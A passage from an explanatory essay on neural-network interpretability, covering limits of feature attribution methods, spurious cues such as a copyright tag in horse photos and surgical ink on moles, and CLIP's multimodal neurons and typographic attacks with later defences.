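
Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features the model uses although they are irrelevant to the task (spurious features), and telling people what to change to get a different decision (recourse).

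The theorem is about what people can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Later papers have described it inaccurately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Another paper from 2026, discussed below, says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP each satisfy both.

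### Worst cases and trained networks

This theorem, like the one about preferred images in *Don't trust your eyes*, concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often training produces functions like f₂. A rule could give correct answers for nearly every network trained so far and still fail a worst-case test.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on tabular and image datasets, in which Integrated Gradients and SHAP often performed close to random guessing on trained models. These results suggest that the problem illustrated by f₂ also arises in practice, though experiments on particular datasets can't establish how the methods perform on every task.

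The plain gradient can succeed where the complete methods fail. At x = 1 it is 1 for f₁ and −2 for f₂, which correctly predicts the response to any change too small to cross a bend. The gradient measures sensitivity instead of contribution, which was a weakness in the previous section, but here the applicant needs to know the sensitivity.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For f₁ and f₂, evaluating each function at 1 and at 1.1 is enough to show how its output changes when the input rises from 1 to 1.1. Repeated evaluation can outperform much more complicated attribution methods because it measures the model's behaviour instead of inferring it.

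Direct evaluation takes a lot of computation when many features can change together. Even with only two values per pixel, 10 pixels have 1,024 combinations and 20 pixels have more than a million. A researcher can use the method on a whole photograph only if they can say which few features matter for the task.

### What a defender can reply

The simplest reply is that nobody should expect a score to predict the effect of a further change. In f₂, moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1, and the attribution correctly equals that increase. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an insurance premium calculated from a customer's credit record, where the number itself matters and people may want to see how the inputs add up to it. For that purpose, completeness is clearly useful, and the slope at the final value may be irrelevant.

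This is a good defence of the scores, but a weaker defence of how people use them. The same paper recommends Integrated Gradients for debugging networks and extracting rules from them, and both tasks often require knowing what the network would do with a different input.

The reply is strongest when the input and the baseline differ in one feature. The score then equals the change in activation that an experimenter would measure by changing that feature. When several features differ, completeness still guarantees that the scores sum to the total change in activation, but an individual score need not match the result of any single experiment. On input A with the plain ball as baseline, the Shapley score of 1.5 for stripes averages two experiments. Adding stripes to the ball raises h by 2, and adding them after removing the roundness raises it by 1. Reporting both results would be more informative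 than reporting only their average.

A defender can also choose a baseline to suit the question. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, x gets a score of 0.1 for f₁ and −0.2 for f₂, so the attributions distinguish the two functions. The theorem's construction needs space for the function to bend between the baseline and the region in question, and a nearby baseline removes most of that space. But the new scores no longer explain most of the output, and the applicant could learn just as much by evaluating the functions at 0.9 and 1.

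### Inputs that vary together

SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a dataset. For inputs that have not yet been switched on, it averages over values from the data. The marginal version draws these values regardless of the inputs already on, while the conditional version draws only values that occur together with those inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only if the inputs vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only the marginal version.

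The difference affects what we can infer about a unit from a score. For example, g computes ReLU(2s − 1) and ignores roundness. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show striped things with nothing round, like input A, and the other half show plain balls. The average of g over the dataset is 0.5, and its value on A is 1, so there is a change of 0.5 to explain.

| Known about the picture | Expected g, marginal | Expected g, conditional |
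|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It has stripes | 1 | 1 |
| It is not round | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting score for stripes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resulting score for roundness | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to A's lack of roundness, because everything in this dataset that isn't round has stripes. This attribution is useful for guessing g's activation from partial information, but it is false as an explanation of why g fired, because making A round would leave g at 1.

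The marginal version gets this right, but only by evaluating g on striped balls and plain flat things, which don't occur in the data. A real network may respond strangely to these combinations, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that they could produce misleading scores.

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for claims about the world. For example, an attribution score for income in a loan model doesn't show that earning more would make anyone more likely to repay. But the warning seems too strong for claims about the network itself, because replacing an input and running the network again is an intervention on the network, whatever produced the correlation in the data.

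The other 2026 paper, a preprint titled *The Attribution Impossibility*, also concerns correlated inputs. In it, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads claim to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. They call a ranking faithful if it matches a model's own scores, stable if it stays the same after the model is retrained from a different random start, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up.

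Their proof takes four lines. It assumes that retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, two features that usually vary together. A complete and stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The argument is valid, and they checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But the conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and Lean can't confirm that real models satisfy that assumption.

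The empirical part is more informative. Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature-importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their main example is gradient-boosted decision trees, which build many small trees in sequence, and they say that the size of the effect in neural networks depends on the architecture. The rankings are also global, summarising a feature's importance over many inputs, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how reliable an explanation of one activation is.

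Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP scores, and reporting a tie where the models disagree about two equivalent features. This suits a bank that wants to know which features its training procedure tends to favour, but it would not help someone who asks why a unit in one network fired, because the other models may use the same inputs differently.

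## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Researchers can also use an attribution as a hint about where to edit an input before running the model again. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), with a classifier that recognised some photographs of horses by a copyright tag near the corner.

The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to respond to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Blocking his view was an intervention that exposed a cue nobody could have inferred from his correct answers.

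### Nearly equal scores on horses

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare two classifiers, one of which was a neural network already trained to recognize ImageNet's classes.

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that is not a neural network. It converts the photograph to shades of grey, describes the edges in many small patches, and summarises these descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. The score for "horse" is a weighted sum of the summaries. The best-known part of this case therefore isn't strictly an explanation of why a neural network unit fired, but researchers can use the same tests on a unit.

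Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs of a class above all other photographs. Over the 20 classes, the neural network averaged 72% and the Fisher vector classifier 60%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so nothing in the test results suggested that the two classifiers recognised horses differently.

The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps mainly highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

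### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the class score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. A unit's share is called its relevance, R. The basic rule for unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here j runs over the units that i feeds into, and zᵢⱼ is what i adds to j's total, usually i's activation times the connecting weight. The sum over k covers everything that feeds into j.

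On the striped ball in the toy network, s and r are both 1, h is 2, g is 1 and the "tiger" logit is 3. LRP gives h a relevance of 2 and g a relevance of 1. Stripes add 2 to h's total and roundness adds 1, so stripes get two thirds of h's relevance (1.33) and roundness gets one third (0.67). The fixed −1 gets no share. All of g's relevance goes to stripes, which brings their score to 2.33, and the two scores add up to the logit of 3.

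Like Shapley values, these scores may differ from the effect of an edit. Removing the roundness would lower the logit by 1, and removing the stripes would lower it by 3.

LRP is a family of rules, and the scores depend on which rule the researcher picks. Suppose a unit's activation and relevance are both 1, and one input contributes 3 to its total while another contributes −2. The basic rule gives these inputs scores of 3 and −2. The version that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their image network gives them 2 and −1, and the version they used for networks that play video games gives them 1 and 0, with all three pairs adding up to 1.

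For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step divides each patch's relevance equally among its pixels, so the map can show that a patch in the corner mattered but not which marks in it did.

### Grouping the maps

Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It shrinks every map for a class to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers and links each map to the few others it most resembles. It then searches for groups of maps with many links within the group and few to maps outside it.

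SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a table that records the links. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. For example, four maps that form two unconnected pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second value indicates two groups. Real groups usually have some stray links between them, so the lowest eigenvalues are only close to zero, but a clear jump still suggests the number of groups.

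The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses fell into four groups:

- the horse and rider
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the tag in upright photographs
- the tag in wide photographs.

The neural network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed those groups.

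SpRAy sorts the maps automatically, but someone still has to look at a group and notice what its members share. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it produces this summary "without any human interaction", which is true only of the sorting. Here, the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual maps. The method compares maps position by position, so it would probably miss a tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph.

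### Removing and inserting the tag

To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited it out of horse photographs. The classifier's score for "horse" fell, and in their examples it no longer classified the photographs as horses. The relevance in the corner disappeared, while the rest of the relevance map stayed the same. The neural network's score hardly changed.

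They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it. When they pasted in the copyright tag, the classifier classified the picture as a horse.

Removing the tag shows that it was necessary for the label on those photographs, and inserting it shows that it was sufficient in the picture of the car. Neither edit explains how the classifier recognised the four fifths of horse photographs that had no tag. Pasting something else into the same corner, such as a date stamp, would test whether any small, sharp marks there could produce the label.

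Why the classifier learned to use the tag is a separate question, and the evidence comes from the training data. The tag appears on a fifth of the horse photographs and hardly anywhere else, so it is a reliable sign of a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the classifier summarises each part of the picture separately, so it can easily give the bottom left corner its own weights. The neural network had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. These facts plausibly explain the difference between the two models, but testing the explanation would require removing the tags from the training photographs and retraining the Fisher vector classifier.

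The evidence is weaker for the other cues in the study. For instance, both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. Those photographs often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, so either the hurdle or the pose could be responsible. The neural network's maps highlight the horse and the rider's knees, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network does not use the hurdle. They may well be right, but their conclusion rests on those maps, and painting out the hurdles would test it directly.

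Similarly, the Fisher vector classifier's maps for boats highlight the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the neural network's map still showed evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The missing water could explain the Fisher vector classifier's error, but so could the many other differences between a wreck on land and a boat at sea.

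### Surgical ink on moles

Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink before an operation. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested whether the ink affects a neural network's estimate of the probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They ran the network on three images of each of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas): one without ink, one with a purple surgical marking, and one cropped to remove the marking.

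Specificity here is the share of benign moles that the network classified as benign.

| Version | Specificity | Benign moles classified as melanoma | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| Marked | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

With ink, the network wrongly classified more than half of the benign moles as melanoma. It made 41 more errors than without ink, so its label changed from benign to melanoma for at least 41 moles.

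The paired design holds the mole fixed and changes the ink, which comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. Comparing marked moles with different, unmarked ones would have been much less informative, because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. The marked moles in a hospital's archive are therefore probably more dangerous on average, and a network that ignored the ink would still give them higher scores.

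A heat map of a marked mole can't replace this comparison. It might highlight the ink, but it would not show whether the network would have classified the mole as benign without the ink. The network got 17 moles wrong even when they were unmarked, so removing the ink may well not have corrected those errors. The pairs let a researcher check this for each mole, whereas the fall in specificity describes only the whole set.

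The cropped versions are harder to interpret. If cropping had removed only the ink, errors should have returned to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture, and at least one of these changes apparently reduced errors further. Someone comparing only the marked and cropped versions would have blamed the ink for 55 extra errors instead of 41.

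Marked and unmarked photographs of the same mole can also differ slightly in lighting and angle. Photographing some unmarked moles twice would show how much the label varies because of these differences, but they seem unlikely to account for a change this large.

### Where the cue is and what it is

Suppose a heat map highlights the ink and a paired test confirms that the ink changes the label. The network might still be responding to the ink's purple colour, the shape of the lines or their sharp edges. A hospital that switched to green ink would want to know which of these it was. It could find out by drawing the same lines in several colours and by adding purple patches with soft edges.

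The Fisher vector classifier converts photographs to grey, so the copyright tag's colour can matter only through its brightness. The tag's words probably don't matter, because the classifier works from the edges in small patches, although a written label can change how some later networks classify an object. Scrambling the letters while keeping their size and contrast would test whether the words matter, and moving the tag to the top right would show how much its position matters.

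Lapuschkin and colleagues did more to investigate a cue that they found in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty strips by copying the pixels along its edges. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth blue strips. Using SpRAy, they found a small group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the top and bottom borders. They had missed this group when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes.

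They then filled the strips in other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score.

| What fills the strips | Texture | Average score on aeroplane photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied edge pixels (the original method) | Usually smooth | Used for comparison |
| One sky-blue colour | None | Falls slightly |
| One random colour | None | Falls considerably more |
| Random noise | Strong | Falls most |

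The heat map showed only which areas of the picture mattered, but this experiment changes what is in them. Sky blue and a single random colour are equally smooth, so the difference between their scores suggests that colour matters. Noise lowers the score more than a single random colour does, so texture seems to matter too. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network detects aeroplanes partly by smooth, sky-coloured areas at the top and bottom of the picture.

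Smooth strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" scores of photographs without aeroplanes, and strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides. This makes sense because photographs of the sky usually don't include buildings or trees.

The evidence for colour is weaker than the evidence for texture. A random colour usually creates a sharp line where the strip meets the sky, while sky blue often blends in. The researchers noticed that the network reacts strongly to boundaries between two smooth areas. Fading the random colour into the picture would help to separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the line. The borders were also only a partial cue, since the maps for most aeroplane photographs concentrated on the aeroplane itself.

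### When nobody suspects the cue

Anyone who sees a heat map centred on a copyright tag will probably suspect the tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for.

The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding false cues to the images so that they knew what each network had learned. For example, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every hand X-ray from one age group. Other networks learned from images with stripes or a blurred background.

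To check whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then added the cue and counted how often the network switched to the class that the cue had accompanied in training. They treated a network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This repeats over many images the edit of pasting a tag onto the sports car. Because the researchers also controlled the training data, they could show that the cue's presence there caused the reliance, which was only an inference for the horses.

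They next compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the similarity between the two for hand X-rays that contain the tag, measured with SSIM, which compares small patches of two images. They count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
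| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a fair extent when the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). So a map that highlights a tag is not good evidence that the network uses it, and someone still has to remove the tag to check.

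Guided Backprop had the highest scores in both rows. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backprop partly copies the image and emphasises edges, since a printed tag has many sharp edges. Some of the similarity in both rows may also come from SSIM, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it there.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the methods gave a clear warning in this situation. The blurred background was hard to detect even in images that contained it. They also cite a network for diagnosing hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image and leave no particular region to highlight.

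*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But even if a method produces measurably different explanations for a sound network and a defective one, a person might not notice the difference, or might not know how to interpret it with only one network to examine.

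Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible false cues.

One group of participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. A second group saw results from TCAV, which estimates how much a class score depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

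| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That may slightly understate the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, since people who saw them rated the defective network a point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated both the same. But their median rating for the defective network was 3, the middle of the scale, so they were less confident in it but did not reject it.

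The warning did not change the median for SmoothGrad. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV had a median below the middle of the scale. TCAV can test for a false cue only after someone has thought of that cue.

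## A unit that fires for Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, a system that OpenAI announced in 2021, can read words in images, whereas the horse classifier responded to a copyright tag but probably not to the words on it. CLIP's vision side turns an image into a list of numbers, and its language side does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet so that an image's numbers would match its caption's. Captions often mention people, brands and fictional characters, so the vision side had to learn to recognise them.

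In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the units near the end of CLIP's vision side. Unit 244 of a mid-sized CLIP model fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, spiders, spider-themed icons and images of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. For comparison, they show a unit in Inception v1 that fires for people's faces but doesn't respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They call unit 244 multimodal and liken it to a human brain cell, described in 2005, that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

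### How the researchers established what excites it

Two members of the team first noticed the unit while looking at dataset examples, the images from a large collection that activate a unit most. The team also made images designed to activate the units strongly, and rendered English words as images to see which words activated each unit most.

Preferred images work badly for a unit with triggers as different as a costume and a word. The search tends to find only one of them or to blend several into nonsense. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, or facet, such as faces, logos or text. They collected images of the theme and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from ordinary images by their activations in an early layer. They then searched for the image x that maximises

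f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of early activations, f computes the unit's activation from that list, and w contains the classifier's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the bracket contains each early activation times its gradient, as in Gradient × Input. An early activation of 2 with a gradient of 3 and a theme weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the total. An early activation with a gradient of 0 adds nothing, even if it is highly typical of the theme.

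A preferred image for the text facet will contain letter-like shapes partly because the search rewards them. The pictures of words are better evidence that the unit responds to text, because nobody optimised them to excite it.

The team also examined the whole range of activation for three other units, which respond to Donald Trump, mental illness and East Africa. They divided the range into equal bands and sampled a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. Over 90% of the images that activated the Trump unit most strongly (more than 30 standard deviations from zero) were related to him. The East Africa unit fired most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but its moderate activations, which are much more common, seemed mostly related to people's ethnicity.

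These plots show what share of the images at a given activation strength belong to the category, but not what share of the category's images activate the unit that strongly. Suppose the top band contains 10 images, 9 of them of Trump, and a middle band contains 10,000 images, 100 of them of Trump. The plot would show 90% for the top band and 1% for the middle band, even though most of the pictures of Trump activate the unit only moderately.

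The team did not do this labelling for unit 244. There is good evidence that Spider-Man, spiders and the word "spider" can all excite it, but weaker evidence about what its moderate activations usually indicate.

### A correct label and an unknown trigger

Suppose unit 244 fires on a photograph of a child in a Spider-Man costume holding a book with "spider" in its title. The label "Spider-Man unit" is correct, but it doesn't identify whether the costume, the word or both made the unit fire. Each firing is less informative because the unit has such varied triggers, and would be much easier to explain if the unit responded only to the written word.

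As with the dog-fur unit and the spoon, we can find out by editing the photograph. We cover the costume in one copy and the title in another, then compare the activations. Knowing what the unit responds to in general helps us choose what to cover, but we still have to measure the effect of covering it.

### Eight units and a toyshop

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tried to explain individual activations in this way. They used a photograph of toy animals that VGG16 classified as "toyshop" and chose eight active units from a layer in which every unit receives information from the whole picture.

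Layer-wise relevance propagation produced nearly the same heat map for all eight units. Gu and colleagues argue that this happens because the same lower units are active, and so receive relevance, whichever unit the calculation starts from.

They therefore made a second map for each unit, computed as if the signs of all its incoming weights were reversed. They subtracted this map from the original and set negative values to zero. The example below uses invented numbers for a unit with an activation of 2.

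| Part of the picture | Unit's own map | Map with reversed weights | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Edges of the shelves | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Panda | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The subtraction removes parts that have similar scores in both maps. The remaining scores no longer add up to the activation, so the contrastive map shows what sets the unit apart rather than everything that contributed to its activation.

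In the real photograph, the contrastive maps for three of the units highlighted the lion, the gorilla and the monkey. Two others highlighted the eyes of the elephant and the bird, one highlighted the panda, and the last two both highlighted the tiger.

To test the maps, Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point with the dataset's average colours at those positions, then remeasured all eight activations. Covering the patch from a unit's own map lowered that unit's activation significantly, in some cases perhaps to zero, and often lowered it more than the other seven.

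This is good evidence that something in the lion patch helped make the "lion" unit fire on this photograph. The other patches are controls, because if any small patch lowered all the activations equally, we could have learned nothing about individual units from the maps. But the test can't show whether the unit responded to the lion's colour, its outline or some smaller detail, or whether it responds to lions in other pictures. Gu and colleagues also found that many active units had the same map, as the two "tiger" units did, so a map may not explain how two units differ.

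Contrastive maps had a smaller advantage when Gu and colleagues tested them on class scores across ImageNet's validation set. In VGG16, covering the map's highest point lowered the score for the correct class by an average of 0.39 with the contrastive method used for the toyshop and 0.37 with ordinary relevance propagation. Covering a random patch lowered it by 0.08. Guided Backprop did best, at 0.45, although its maps partly copy the image's edges.

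The toyshop experiment also didn't measure how the units affected the logit for the label "toyshop". The "lion" unit might have raised it, lowered it or had no effect. Covering the lion wouldn't show which, because the patch affects other units too. Researchers would have to ablate the "lion" unit alone and recalculate the logit.

### The apple that CLIP labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues suspected that units which respond to both objects and words would make CLIP easy to fool. To test this, they attached wrong labels to ordinary objects and checked how CLIP classified them. CLIP classified an apple as an "iPod" when the apple had a piece of paper with that word on it. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the apple without the paper.

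The apple was the same in both cases, so attaching the paper very probably changed the classification. But an iPod is also a small rectangle, so the paper's shape might have contributed. The article also includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times and no paper. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%, so the word can have this effect by itself.

The result also depends on the available answers. CLIP compares an image with phrases the user supplies, and the ImageNet classes don't include an apple with a word on it. The experiment explains why CLIP chose "iPod" rather than a kind of apple, but it doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the apple. A user who added "an apple with a label that reads iPod" to the phrases might get that answer instead.

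The team then measured how often such attacks succeed on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They wrote the text in eight fixed places, which changed about 7–8% of the pixels, and counted an attack as successful if the target class became the top answer. The table gives results for a simple classifier that uses CLIP's activations.

| Text added | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
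| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units that seemed sensitive to text. For example, the unit that fires for piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Finding the words this way suggests that these units help to produce the errors, but someone could have guessed without studying any units that "trash" would suggest a waste container. The researchers found "shark" by trying short class names.

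In its announcement of the research, OpenAI wrote that "forcing the finance neuron to fire" could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. It described doing this by adding text to the image. The text also changes the activations of many other units, so the experiment shows the effect of the text but doesn't isolate the effect of the finance unit.

### Measuring one unit's share

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximate formula that would help to answer this question. If we ignore a scaling factor and differences between positions in the image, a phrase's logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer of units:

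logit ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each a is a unit's activation, and each v is the phrase's weight on that unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attaching the paper changes the "iPod" logit minus the "apple" logit from −3 to 5. One unit's activation rises from 0 to 4, and its weight is 0.5 higher for "iPod" than for "apple". That unit therefore accounts for 4 × 0.5 = 2 of the change of 8.

Two interventions would test this calculation on the full network:

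- Run the labelled apple with this unit set back to 0 and the rest of its layer unchanged. The difference should fall from 5 to 3, so the answer would still be "iPod".
- Run the unlabelled apple with this unit raised to 4. The difference should rise from −3 to −1, so the answer would still be "apple".

In this example, the unit contributed to the error but was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. To show that the unit mattered more than others, researchers would have to repeat both interventions on other units whose activations changed.

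Goh and colleagues made one intervention inside the network, on units related to emotions. They ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the activation of the unit with the highest attribution for an emotion word, and confirmed that the word's logit increased. This shows that the unit can affect the output, but not how much it contributes when CLIP classifies a real photograph.

### The parts of CLIP that carry written words

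Later researchers made interventions of this kind for written words, but mostly on components called attention heads. Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, where attention heads copy information between positions and a separate summary position gathers information from all the image's patches. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so it isn't a unit in the sense used here.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added wrong words to ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the summary position. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time. This accuracy shows that information about the word is available there, but not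 that CLIP uses it to choose a label.

To test that, Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to text and ablated their contributions to the summary position one after another. They kept an ablation only if it improved accuracy on the photographs with wrong words, and they stopped before accuracy on clean photographs fell by one percentage point. In the end they ablated at most about 10% of the heads, and accuracy on a version of ImageNet with added words rose by up to 22 points.

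They selected the heads for their effect on such images, so some improvement was to be expected. But accuracy also rose by up to 31 points on other collections, including photographs of real objects with written labels. In another experiment, they reduced or increased how much information the selected heads took from the image, and the effect of the written words fell or rose accordingly. This is strong causal evidence about the heads as a group, but it doesn't show which head, if any, was decisive for a particular image.

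In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads without class labels. They broke each head's output into learned features and examined the images that activated each feature. A feature probably represented an object if its images showed similar objects, and text if they had little in common except writing. A separate measure, based on whether attention to the text strengthened a feature, mostly agreed with this classification in the later layers.

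On one collection of photographs with misleading labels, average accuracy across five versions of CLIP was 46% without a defence, 64% with Dyslexify and 82% with the new method. But on another collection, the best result that Liu and colleagues report, 71.6%, is slightly below the 72.2% originally published for Dyslexify. Suppressing the heads also lowered accuracy on clean photographs, by 1 point on average and by 2.9 points in the largest model. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large reduced the largest model's loss to 0.4 points.

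An edit can restore the right answer without identifying the components that caused the wrong one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that changing about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons reduced the success rate of text attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%. The researchers first located the text with separate software, then used the neurons to create very large activations at those positions, which masked the text. Covering the text in the image itself worked about as well, with a success rate of 7.6%. The edit therefore works much like covering the text, and its success doesn't show that these neurons read the text or caused the wrong answers.

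### Units with unrelated triggers

The triggers of unit 244 have Spider-Man in common, but not every unit has such a clear theme. Goh and colleagues checked 50 CLIP units and judged 76% interpretable, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers also based these judgements on preferred images and on the dataset examples and words that activated each unit most strongly, so they may have missed units that respond to something else at moderate activations.

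It can be hard to tell whether two triggers are unrelated. GoogLeNet's unit 55, which fires for cats and cars, might respond to something they share, such as a resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights. Goh and colleagues rejected this explanation because the unit's preferred images showed a whole cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. That is reasonable evidence, but the search that generated these images could have added the whiskers for other reasons. A more direct test would be to show the unit eyes and headlights on their own, then cats and cars with those parts covered.

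Some mixed units in CLIP respond to things that are only superficially related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings, and to things associated with each of them. Goh and colleagues suggest that such units may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, but they haven't ruled out coincidence.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found mixed units by following each neuron's contribution through the later attention heads to CLIP's output, a list of numbers. A given neuron's contribution points in roughly the same direction for every image, so they could describe it with a few phrases from CLIP's language side. One neuron's description included both stretch limousines and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. They also used these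 accidental combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassified. This is evidence that the combinations affect CLIP's answers, although an added object may also affect other neurons.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that a neuron's effect through the later heads was significant for less than 2% of images. Oikarinen and Weng found that the impact of a unit in ResNet-50 was spread over many more images. But the two studies measured different effects, and Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with its average instead of setting activations to zero.

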